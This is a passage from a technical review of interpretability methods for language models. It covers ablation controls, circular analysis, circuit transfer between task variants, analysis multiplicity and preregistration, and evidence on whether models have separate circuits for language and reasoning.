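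The neuron result rests mainly on four tasks, two of which come from the same benchmark. On true-or-false expressions, most of the models were not far above guessing before ablation, so accuracy had little room to fall. On the names task, removing the neuron circuit had no effect. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few learned patterns. Ablating the 256 features common to most names examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from example to example. This may explain why removing the neuron circuit had no effect.

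The circuits also differed in size, which matters because a larger ablation usually does more harm. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG neuron circuit for ARC's challenge questions had about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits averaged about 2,600. Removing the smaller circuit still harmed performance on the challenge questions more than removing the others did, so size can't explain that gap. The circuit for the colours task had about 6,900 neurons, while the others averaged about 1,200, so size may explain part of the gap on that task.

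Size also affects the random control for components. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contained all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so none were left to form a random set of MLP blocks. This makes the necessity figures for components harder to interpret than those for neurons. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it doesn't use the random control.

Li and Subramani also divided each pair of component circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, using only components that appeared in every example's list. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing an exclusive part generally harmed other tasks at least as much as its own. Addition was again the exception: removing its exclusive part reduced accuracy on addition by 95 per cent, but on the other tasks by only 25 per cent. The scoring may explain some of this difference,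 because a damaged model can still get a multiple-choice answer right by chance but will rarely get a sum right that way.

Feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neuron circuits, with an average gap of 28 per cent of normal accuracy compared with 30 per cent for neurons. They were only slightly more consistent, but had about a tenth as many units. Neuron circuits were less specific when each example's list contained the top 30 per cent of neurons instead of the top 10 per cent, and the average gaps shrank to 18 and 15 points. The study covered only short-answer tasks in models with up to 4 billion parameters, so results may differ for larger models or longer tasks.

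### When the wrong set does more damage

Another way to select units, borrowed from brain imaging, is to compare activity during a task with activity during a similar task that doesn't require the ability of interest. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tried this on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Their units were the individual numbers in each layer's output, not MLP neurons.

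To find social units, they compared activations on 10 stories about a person's false belief with activations on 10 stories about an outdated photograph. To find mathematical units, they compared hard and easy arithmetic. They then zeroed the top 1 per cent of units, the bottom 1 per cent, or a random 1 per cent, with 15 random draws per model.

On three social and three mathematical benchmarks, removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls. On MATH, a set of competition problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing either the top or the random ones. This may be because a unit can score low by responding strongly in the opposite direction, in which case the bottom units aren't an inactive control.

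Jamaa and colleagues found that removing the mathematical units hurt performance on all three social benchmarks more than removing the social units did. This is strong evidence against the claim that the selected social units are the ones social reasoning depends on. But it fills only half of the two-by-two table. The comparison did not include how removing the social units affects mathematics, so the mathematical units might matter more for everything.

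The study doesn't rule out that the models have separate units for the two abilities. Ten stories per condition are very few for ranking so many units, and zeroing part of a layer's output also removes what earlier layers contributed to it.

### Double dissociation without modules

Neuropsychologists have long used double dissociations, in which two patients show opposite patterns of impairment, to infer the structure of the mind. For example, one patient with brain damage could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones, while another could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones. The traditional explanation is that the brain has a separate module for each kind of word.

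David Plaut's 1995 paper *Double dissociation without modularity* challenged this inference. Plaut used a network that had learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. A group of "clean-up" units helped the network settle on the right meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the network relied more on the clean-up units to read them, and more on the direct connections from spelling to read abstract words. Cutting the connections from spelling mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and cutting those to the clean-up units mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. Yet the network used both pathways for both kinds of word, so neither pathway was a module for one kind.

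Different random lesions to the same pathway could also produce either pattern, so someone who looked through enough of them could find a double dissociation within one pathway. This is another reason to average over many ablations instead of reporting the pair with the clearest dissociation.

Bullinaria replied that Plaut's result is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. The two pathways do contribute in different proportions to the two kinds of word, so the dispute is mostly about whether to call them modules, a word Bullinaria recommends avoiding. In earlier work with Nick Chater, Bullinaria had found that random damage to large networks without such a division produced only single dissociations. Small networks sometimes showed double dissociations, but only because individual hidden units had large effects, and the double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew.

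A double dissociation does not always mean that a network has separate modules. Bullinaria accepts that general damage to a network without modules can produce a double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity protect items in different ways. Chater argues that double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules, although even a single dissociation can count against every model that fails to reproduce it.

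In a language model, a double dissociation between the agreement and capitals sets would show that the sets contribute differently to the two tasks. Both tasks might still need both sets, as both kinds of word did in Plaut's network. The smaller drops in the two-by-two table give some evidence of whether they do. If removing the capitals set lowers performance on agreement by 15 points more than removing a matched random set does, agreement partly depends on the capitals set.

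### Keeping a set instead of removing it

To test whether a set can do a task on its own, researchers ablate the rest of the model. In Shi and colleagues' version of this test, the names and years circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, ran circuits on one another's tasks. They found circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, each of which preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance on its own task. Everything outside the circuit received its activation from an altered prompt. They measured faithfulness as

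(m − b′)/(b − b′),

where m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on the original prompts and b′ is its score on the altered ones. If b is 4, b′ is −4 and m is 2, faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75.

Circuits that shared more components generally did better on each other's tasks (correlation 0.86). The circuits for three versions of the years task, about dates, prices and number sequences, worked well on one another's tasks. Most pairs of circuits for unrelated tasks scored near zero.

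At moderate overlap, however, the correlation was unreliable. The circuits for naming a capital city's country and for naming a thing's category, such as gems for diamonds, had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Hanna and colleagues point out that the category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks too. Researchers should therefore report scores in both directions and the size of each circuit.

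## Does the separation survive new prompts, new tasks and other analysis choices?

If ablation and transfer tests reuse the prompts on which the researcher found the neurons, two lists of neurons can look separate even if the model has no neurons specialized for either task. New prompts solve this problem, but the separation may still disappear with different wording, a different task that draws on the same ability, or a different scoring rule.

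### How selection turns noise into separation

Imagine that no neuron has a consistent effect on agreement or capitals. Removing a neuron changes the right answer's lead by about 0.005 logits on any one prompt, up or down at random, and by nothing on average. A researcher measures these effects on 100 agreement prompts. A neuron's average effect over 100 prompts is typically about 0.0005 logits from zero, but the 500 largest of 458,752 such averages are about 3.3 times that size. If the effects add up, removing those 500 neurons lowers the lead on the same prompts by

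500 × 3.3 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.8 logits.

Removing the neurons on the agreement list changes the average lead by only about 0.01 logits on new agreement prompts or on capitals prompts. The capitals list shows the opposite pattern, so together the two lists produce a clear double dissociation. Matched random sets wouldn't expose the error, because nobody chose them to fit these prompts and removing them does almost nothing.

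*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) called this mistake circular analysis, or double dipping. The researchers demonstrated it with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. Within one brain region, they used all the data to select points whose activity differed between conditions. They then trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half.

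The researchers first selected the points using all the data, before separating out the test runs. The classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the judgement with over 90 per cent accuracy, but it did equally well when random numbers replaced the scans. When the researchers selected the points without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75 per cent and remained significant.

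Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues didn't conclude that all 57 were wrong, because the resulting distortion may often be small or affect only a side result.

Circularity can also arise when the selection looks neutral. Suppose a researcher picks neurons by their total score on both tasks, then uses the same scores to test which task they favour. With 400 agreement prompts and 100 capitals prompts, the capitals scores are noisier, so chance will tend to inflate the selected neurons' capitals scores more than their agreement scores. The neurons will then seem to favour capitals.

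In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur in searches for small circuits. They searched Pythia-160m for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer to a task, then examined 855 claims that one head fewer would be enough. Each claim was false for every set the search had proposed, yet 151 of them looked true on the 256 prompt pairs the search had used. They also simulated a sequential test, which keeps drawing prompts and accepts a claim only when the evidence passes a fixed threshold. This test accepted the false claims in 0.1 per cent of 171,000 trials.

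The simplest remedy is to select neurons on one half of the data and test them on the other, as *Truth Neurons* (2025) did for neurons linked to truthfulness. Choosing the k or the layer that gives the clearest separation is also selection, so a study that tunes them needs three batches of prompts: one to rank the neurons, one to choose k and the layer, and one to measure the separation. If prompts are scarce, researchers can rotate the batches through these roles, as long as they repeat the whole selection each time.

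Running the whole pipeline on an untrained network is a useful check here too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that this comparison eliminated some false discoveries from probes and substantially reduced other effects.

### New prompts, new templates and new tasks

The data held back for the final test can differ from the selection data to a greater or lesser degree, and the degree determines how general a claim the test can support:

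| Held back for the test | Example, after selecting on "The keys near the door" | Claim that a surviving separation supports |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | "The cups near the door" | The neurons matter for prompts of this form |
| New templates | "The cups that the guard lost" | The neurons matter for agreement |
| New tasks | Choosing "himself" or "herself" to match a noun | The neurons matter for grammar |

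Testing on new prompts rules out the noise in the example above, but not an effect of wording. For instance, Wu and colleagues found two groups of agreement templates that would pass this test as if they were separate tasks.

New templates should also contain new items. If Peru appears in both the selection prompts and the test prompts, neurons that store facts about Peru could be mistaken for neurons for capitals in general. This is a realistic concern because the neurons that Yavuz selected for one two-step question had little effect on other questions of the same form.

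*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researchers often trained a probe on one phenomenon, such as words like "any" that need a suitable context, and tested it on another, such as verb agreement. They counted a probe as successful only if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels. The equivalent test for neuron lists is to choose grammar neurons from some grammar tasks and recall neurons from some recall tasks, then ablate both lists on a new task of each kind.

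A claim about language models in general must also be tested on more than one trained model. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. All ten models did the names task with at least 91 per cent accuracy. One attention head was enough to carry the answer in two models, four models needed two heads, and three needed three. In the remaining model, the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads.

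### Different circuits for variants of one task

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested how well circuits transfer between variants of the same task in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used four tasks: the names task, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of the boxes. The 32 variants of these tasks changed the wording, the number of items or the vocabulary. For example, one variant of the names task replaced "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y".

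For each variant, they found a circuit with 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. Each circuit contained 5 per cent of the model's connections between components. If f(i, j) is the faithfulness of variant i's circuit on variant j's prompts, the shortfall from using the wrong circuit is

f(j, j) − f(i, j).

Some shortfall could come from the choice of test prompts. To estimate how much, the researchers drew two bootstrap samples of a variant's test prompts and measured how much the faithfulness of that variant's own circuit differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the noise floor at the difference that only 5 per cent of repeats exceeded, typically 5.6 percentage points. They counted a transfer as failed if its shortfall was larger than both variants' noise floors.

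Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. Three of the seven were the change from names to letters, one in each of the three models. Three others involved entity binding with a question about the eighth object in the list instead of an earlier one.

The circuits in these seven pairs still shared many connections. Their Jaccard overlaps were between 0.30 and 0.48, compared with 0.58 for circuits from two halves of one variant's prompts and 0.026 for random circuits. If the circuits are equal in size, R, corrected for chance, is between about 0.60 and 0.87. The true values are probably somewhat lower, because the within-variant circuits came from half as many prompts. Overlap predicted transfer poorly, with a median of 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

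A comparison of two tasks with one template each could therefore mistake a difference in wording for a difference in ability. In Llama, the circuit for questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.52 on questions about the eighth. The entity-binding circuit scored almost the same, 0.50, on a different task, the names task. Transfer between other pairs of tasks was much lower. For example, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding. To show that two tasks use separate circuits, researchers should compare transfer between the tasks with transfer between variants of each one.

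The noise floor accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Some failures exceeded the floor by less than two points, so a new circuit found for the same variant with different prompts might have failed as well. The names-to-letters result is more secure because it recurred in three models.

Mixing variants can also hide differences between their circuits. Rai and colleagues looked for one circuit in an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits found for each task alone. Yet the single-task circuits failed on each other's task, and about 70 per cent of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to only one of them. A circuit that works well on a whole dataset may therefore combine several mechanisms.

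To find such mixtures without labels, they grouped prompts with similar attribution scores and extracted a circuit for each group. In four of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, different groups' circuits clearly covered different variants. Random grouping produced such a split in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

### The number of tasks limits the claim

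Suppose a study has three grammar tasks and three recall tasks, and the neuron lists for tasks of the same ability overlap far more than the lists for tasks of different abilities. The researcher can test whether this could be chance by shuffling the ability labels across the tasks. There are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to label three tasks as grammar, but swapping the two labels doesn't change which tasks are grouped together. Only 10 groupings are therefore distinct, and the p-value can't be below 0.1, however many prompts each task has.

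| Tasks for each ability | Distinct groupings | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |

When the groups are unequal, every labelling is distinct, so adding a fourth task to only one ability lowers the limit as much as adding one to both.

Studying more abilities makes it easier to show that some of them differ, but not to show which ones. PRIMER-e's *Example*, from a statistics guide for ecologists, compares the animals at three sites with four samples each. There are 5,775 ways to group the 12 samples, and the overall difference is significant at p < 0.001. Each pair of sites has only 35 possible groupings, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.029. Two pairs reach that value, but no pair could pass a standard correction for three comparisons, which requires 0.017 or lower.

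A study that can't reach significance can still report the size of the gap and the overlap for every pair of tasks. For this reason, *LigHTS*, a hydrogel study with four samples per condition, gives bootstrap confidence intervals for its pairwise comparisons. Intervals from so few samples are rough, though.

PRIMER-e stresses that the test is valid only for groups chosen before the researcher sees the data. If the researcher instead groups tasks by their observed overlap and then names the groups "grammar" and "recall", the test is circular.

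### Thousands of analyses of one task

Even with fixed prompts and tasks, four values of k, three scores, three kinds of ablation and two ways of handling layers give 72 possible analyses. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 97.5 per cent. Analyses of the same data are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but a researcher who reports only the clearest result still has far more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a false positive.

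*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports ablations of neurons selected for Chinese or English in 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The interaction contrast was significantly positive in all 17, but only 5 had a full double dissociation, with a significant effect for each language. The effect for Chinese was stable when the fraction of ablated neurons changed, but which language had the clearer set of neurons depended on whether the score measured attribution or activation. The only conclusion that held throughout was that most models have some language-specific structure.

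Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined such choices systematically for one task, the names task in GPT-2 small. The aim was to find out whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of how a model works. Mahale registered a plan to combine seven choices, with every option taken from published software:

- seven ways of scoring connections
- seven kinds of ablation
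- up to four kinds of altered prompt, depending on the ablation
- four measures of how good a circuit is
- three thresholds for choosing a circuit's size
- two prompt formats
- five random samples of prompts.

This gave 18,480 combinations. One scoring method failed to run, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, so 7,561 produced a circuit. The share lost at this step ranged from 0.3 to 78 per cent, depending on the measure of circuit quality.

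The median Jaccard overlap between two circuits was only 0.04. Differences in circuit size can explain much of this low overlap. A third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections can have an overlap of at most 0.001 with one of 10,000. Size alone limits the overlap to 0.04 or less in 47 per cent of all pairs, based on Mahale's counts of circuits at each size. The median is therefore weak evidence of how much circuits of similar size overlap.

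Mahale also used a fixed rule to summarise each circuit's size and the layers it mainly used. This rule placed the behaviour in early layers for 48 per cent of the circuits, in late layers for 44 per cent and in middle layers for the rest. If one researcher studied agreement with some of these settings and another studied capitals with others, they could find a large difference in depth even if the tasks used the same layers.

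Two randomly chosen combinations of choices gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. Using the same quality measure for every circuit reduced the rate to 59 per cent, and no other single choice brought it below 70. Comparing only circuits of equal size reduced it to 27 per cent, so size mattered more than any of the registered choices.

Mahale also built random circuits with the same sizes as the real ones and applied the same rule to them. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones disagreed 27 per cent of the time and the random ones 42 per cent, so Mahale concluded that the discovered circuits do contain information. Over all pairs, the result reversed, with the real circuits disagreeing 73 per cent of the time and the random ones 68 per cent. This happened because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model, so the rule produces the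 same statement for every such circuit. A baseline matched for size can therefore still mislead if the comparison pools all the sizes.

Two different circuits might still do the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found. Mahale tested this by checking whether the circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60 per cent of examples, hardly more than their accuracies alone would produce (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale took this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable. The evidence is weak for the smallest circuits, whose accuracy was as low as 51 per cent, because circuits that choose between two names at about chance level will often disagree whatever their mechanisms.

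The study covered one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m with a smaller set of combinations. Without a second task, the results can't show how often a separation between tasks would survive. Lists can change a great deal between analyses while the contrast between tasks stays the same. A researcher could test this by running both tasks through every combination and recording how often each list harms its own task more than the other list does. The combinations share the same prompts, so they aren't independent experiments. Mahale calculated no p-values across them for a similar reason.

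### Preregistration and reporting every cutoff

Preregistration means recording a dated analysis plan before seeing the results. For a claim of separation, the plan should name the tasks and templates, the score, the values of k, the kind of ablation and the rules for excluding data. It should also state which results would count as separate, shared or inconclusive.

Researchers can still explore the data before registering their claims. He and colleagues searched seven language models for small sets of attention heads and ran a pilot to estimate how well each set worked. They then registered their claims, the candidate sets and the number of test prompts they expected to need. On new prompts, 220 of 223 claims passed, and for 89 per cent of those, the number of prompts needed fell within the predicted 80 per cent range. Every set that passed also met its threshold on a further independent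 sample.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of methods for judging explanations of neurons, followed a pilot of 40 neurons with a registered test of 400. The researchers wrote descriptions of three possible outcomes in advance, added the results without changing the rules, and listed the analyses they had not registered. Mahale wrote two abstracts beforehand, one for each possible direction of the results, and logged every later change to the plan.

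A registered comparison can still be misleading. Mahale's plan included the pooled comparison with random circuits, and only a breakdown by size revealed the problem with it. Researchers should report the registered result and label any later analysis as unplanned.

For neuron lists, one of the most useful things to register is a range of cutoffs. The table gives invented results for agreement and capitals, with every list made from half of a task's prompts:

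| Neurons in each list | Shared by two lists for one task | Shared between tasks | Expected by chance | R, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,100 | 54 | 0.30 |
| 20,000 | 13,000 | 8,500 | 872 | 0.63 |

The full table shows that the tasks have different top neurons but share many of the weaker ones. Reporting only the top 500 would make the tasks look separate, and reporting only the top 20,000 would make them look mostly shared. Ablating the lists at each cutoff would show whether the weaker neurons matter. If the study needs a single significance test, the researcher can preregister one cutoff k for it and report the other rows descriptively.

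## Do language models have separate circuits for different abilities?

Large language models contain neurons that matter much more for some abilities than for others. The evidence is strongest for grammar and formal reasoning, such as arithmetic, logic and code. There is weaker evidence that each ability has its own circuit, because tasks share more of the network when researchers look beyond a tiny set of top neurons or study coarser units.

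### Early evidence of shared parts

The first comparisons of circuits used small models and mostly found that circuits for different tasks shared components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the names task with a colours task in GPT-2 Medium. In the colours task, the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. The two circuits contained 32 different attention heads in total, and 25 of these were in both, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. Two random sets of the same sizes as these circuits, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads.

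The shared heads also did similar jobs. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and later "mover" heads use that signal to copy an item from the prompt. In the names task, another group of heads steers the mover heads away from the wrong name. In the colours task, these heads spread their attention over all the colours, and the model was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. Merullo and colleagues made four heads act as they do in the names task, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap, because the researchers used one task's circuit to predict how an intervention would affect the other task.

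The researchers chose the colours task because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the names task, so the result is weak evidence about tasks in general. Only three of the 18 components in the years circuit were also in the names circuit. In GPT-2 Large, the top ten heads for names and the top ten for colours had five in common. In GPT-2 XL they had none in common, but this isn't evidence of separation, because two random lists of ten from the model's 1,200 heads would share none 92 per cent of the time. Four of the heads on XL's names list also acted as mover heads in the colours task.

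Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer to edit strings of symbols in ten ways, such as copying or reversing them. Their circuits consisted of individual numbers in the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. Most pairs of circuits had overlaps between 0.20 and 0.30, and the highest was 0.42. These figures should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which depends on circuit size. The largest circuit kept 39 per cent of the activations, and two random sets that large would have an overlap of 0.24.

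Their transfer scores could also be misleading. The copying circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on a task that swaps the first and last symbols, but only 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different answers. Combining circuits gave better evidence of reuse. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could repeat just the last symbol, but the two together did so with 78 per cent accuracy.

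### Forty-six tasks in six large models

Han and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for separation. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, of which 8 tested language, 20 formal reasoning, 9 physical reasoning and 9 social reasoning. They chose these four domains because neuroscientists associate each with a different network in the human brain, and did not derive the grouping from the models' data.

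The top 0.1 per cent of neurons for two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent (Jaccard index) when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0 per cent when they came from different ones. All six models showed a similar gap. Clustering the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels, largely recovered the four domains (adjusted Rand index 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

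However, neuron lists from different domains overlap far more than chance predicts. In the smallest model, two such lists shared about 80 of their 1,311 neurons on average, compared with about 260 for two lists from the same domain and an expected one or two for random lists.

Neither the paper nor its supplement compares two lists for the same task, so readers can't tell how much the lists differ because of noise alone. The overlap within domains is a partial substitute, because two lists for one task should, on average, share at least as many neurons as lists for two different tasks in that domain. The overlap is 12.9 per cent within domains and 3.0 per cent between them, which means that the lists share about 23 and 6 per cent of their neurons, respectively. R between domains is therefore at most about 6/23, or 0.25. Noise in the lists can't explain a value that low, so the same-circuit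 null is very unlikely to hold between domains.

Tasks in the same domain share 23 per cent of their neurons, but a split-half test is still needed to show how unified each domain is. If two lists for one task shared 90 per cent of their neurons, R within a domain would be only 0.25, and each domain would be a collection of mostly separate circuits with a modest common part. If they shared only 30 per cent, R would be 0.76, and each domain would look much more like a single system.

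Near-duplicate tasks also raise the overlap within domains. Three of the eight language tasks test whether words like "this" and "those" agree with a noun, nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, and seven of the physical tasks use one template. The language tasks overlapped by an average of 9.9 per cent with one another and 1.0 per cent with other tasks. If the three pairs of "this/those" tasks each overlapped by 60 per cent, the other 25 pairs would average only 3.9 per cent. That would still be well above 1.0 per cent, but much weaker evidence for a general language system.

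### What happens when the lists get longer

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with four cutoffs. The last column applies the same upper limit on R as above, after subtracting the overlap expected by chance:

| Neurons in each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio | Highest plausible R between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.20 |
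| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.25 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.47 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 0.69 |

The difference between domains was statistically significant at every cutoff, but it shrank greatly as the lists grew longer. Han and colleagues say this is because longer lists include weaker, less specialised neurons, and because any two large sets from a finite pool tend to overlap more. Chance explains only a small part of the overlap, since two random lists of 5 per cent of the neurons would overlap by 2.6 per cent, about a quarter of the 10.2 per cent observed between domains. The domains differ mainly in their strongest neurons and share many of the weaker ones.

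The weaker neurons may matter for performance. In Qwen2.5 32B, ablating the top 0.05 per cent of neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 15.0 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and 1.2 points on tasks in other domains. Ablating the top 5 per cent lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points respectively. Without a random set of the same size for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 16.6-point drop came from shared neurons and how much from disturbing 5 per cent of the model's neurons.

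### Removing one domain's neurons

In the main ablation experiment, Han and colleagues selected neurons with one task and always measured the damage on a different one. This avoids circular analysis and tests whether the neurons matter for a domain, not just for one set of prompts. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The table gives the drops for each domain, in percentage points:

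| Domain | Its neurons, its other tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

In every domain, ablating that domain's own neurons reduced accuracy more than ablating other domains' neurons did, which is the convincing form of double dissociation. The differences were significant for the first three domains but not for social reasoning (p = 0.074 and 0.146 for the two comparisons), so the evidence for separate social neurons is only suggestive.

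Han and colleagues did not ablate random neurons. This matters less than usual for the main comparison, because the other domains' lists are a tougher control. Each list has the same number of neurons, all with high scores and mostly in the same middle and late layers. Random sets would help to interpret the small drops in one domain when another domain's neurons are ablated, which could come from shared neurons or from general disruption.

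The type of ablation affects what these results mean. The researchers used resample ablation, which replaced the neurons' activations with their values on the altered version of the test prompt. If the two versions of a physics question have the same grammar, the grammar neurons will have nearly the same activations on both. Swapping those activations would then do little harm even if the model needed the neurons to answer. Zero ablation doesn't have this weakness, and in Qwen2.5 32B it gave a similar pattern for language. Zeroing the language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points on the other domains.

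Zero ablation also showed that the model didn't need most of the selected reasoning neurons. Zeroing the physical reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other physical tasks by only 3.7 points, compared with 14.9 when their activations were replaced with those from the altered prompt. For social reasoning, the drops were 1.5 and 5.6 points. Misleading activations in these neurons can push the model towards a wrong answer, but it can usually answer correctly without these neurons, probably because others carry much of the same information.

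The scores also leave out anything that both versions of a prompt need equally, such as the neurons that recognise words or parse a sentence. The results therefore show that choosing between "is" and "are" depends on different neurons from choosing between "floats" and "sinks", but not that a model can reason without the parts that process language.

### Could vocabulary explain the domains?

Tasks in one domain tend to use similar words, so neurons that respond to those words could produce the same grouping without any specialised reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by running the 46 tasks on GPT-2 small, which can represent word meanings but can't do most of the reasoning tasks. It got both versions of a prompt right 77 per cent of the time on language and 3 to 9 per cent of the time on the other domains. In GPT-2 small, overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap between them,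 compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2 small's ratio fell to 1.57, which was only marginally significant.

The comparison is evidence that vocabulary isn't the whole explanation, but GPT-2 small differs from the large models in more than its ability to reason. It has so few neurons that the top 0.1 per cent contains only about 37. Its neuron scores on tasks it can't do are also likely to be noisy, and noise lowers the overlap within a domain whatever the circuits are like. Comparing two neuron lists for the same task in GPT-2 would show how much of the weaker grouping comes from noise.

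The researchers also clustered the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures of word or sentence meaning. The best of these, a sentence-comparison model called SBERT, reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons in a regression that adjusted for any one of the four measures. The effect was much smaller when the regression adjusted for SBERT (a coefficient of 0.14) than for the others (0.38 to 0.47), so similar meaning may explain much of the pattern.

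None of the four measures included the answers. A neuron that helps the model write a number could score high on both arithmetic and code, even if the model works out the two answers differently. But Han and colleagues found that arithmetic tasks in digits and in words used the same neurons, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

### Linguistic form and language use

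Hanna and colleagues compared tasks about linguistic form with tasks about using language. They drew a more cautious conclusion because the form circuits overlapped only slightly more with one another than with the use circuits. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.15 between two form circuits, 0.11 between two use circuits, and 0.11 between a form circuit and a use circuit.

Each circuit was a set of connections between components, just large enough to recover 85 per cent of the model's performance. Circuits for tasks with similar content overlapped most. The overlap was 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, and it averaged 0.27 among three tasks that involve tracking people or objects.

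Nearly all the overlaps were above chance by the uniform hypergeometric test, but that test is too lenient here because every circuit included all the MLP blocks. So Hanna and colleagues also removed the connections that all the circuits shared. The circuits shrank by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, so some circuits still shared connections that were not common to all of them.

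They also tested whether form and use circuits overlap only because the use tasks were written in ordinary language. In Llama 3 8B, they found circuits for arithmetic written in symbols and for repeating a random token. These circuits had an average overlap of 0.09 with the form circuits, about the same as the other use tasks, so ordinary language doesn't explain the overlap.

The transfer test gave more support for a division. When a circuit for one form task was tested on another form task, its median faithfulness was 0.11. The median between two use tasks was 0.14. Between form and use tasks, the medians were 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five form tasks fell into one cluster. The division was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components, or with the individual numbers in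 components' outputs.

Even so, a faithfulness of 0.11 means that a typical form circuit recovers very little of the model's performance on another form task, far less than the almost complete transfer that led Bayat Makou and colleagues to treat different circuits as one mechanism. The form tasks have something in common that the use tasks lack, but they don't share a single circuit. Noise may account for some of the low overlap among the form circuits, because the study had only five tasks in each group and one circuit for each task.

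### Language and arithmetic

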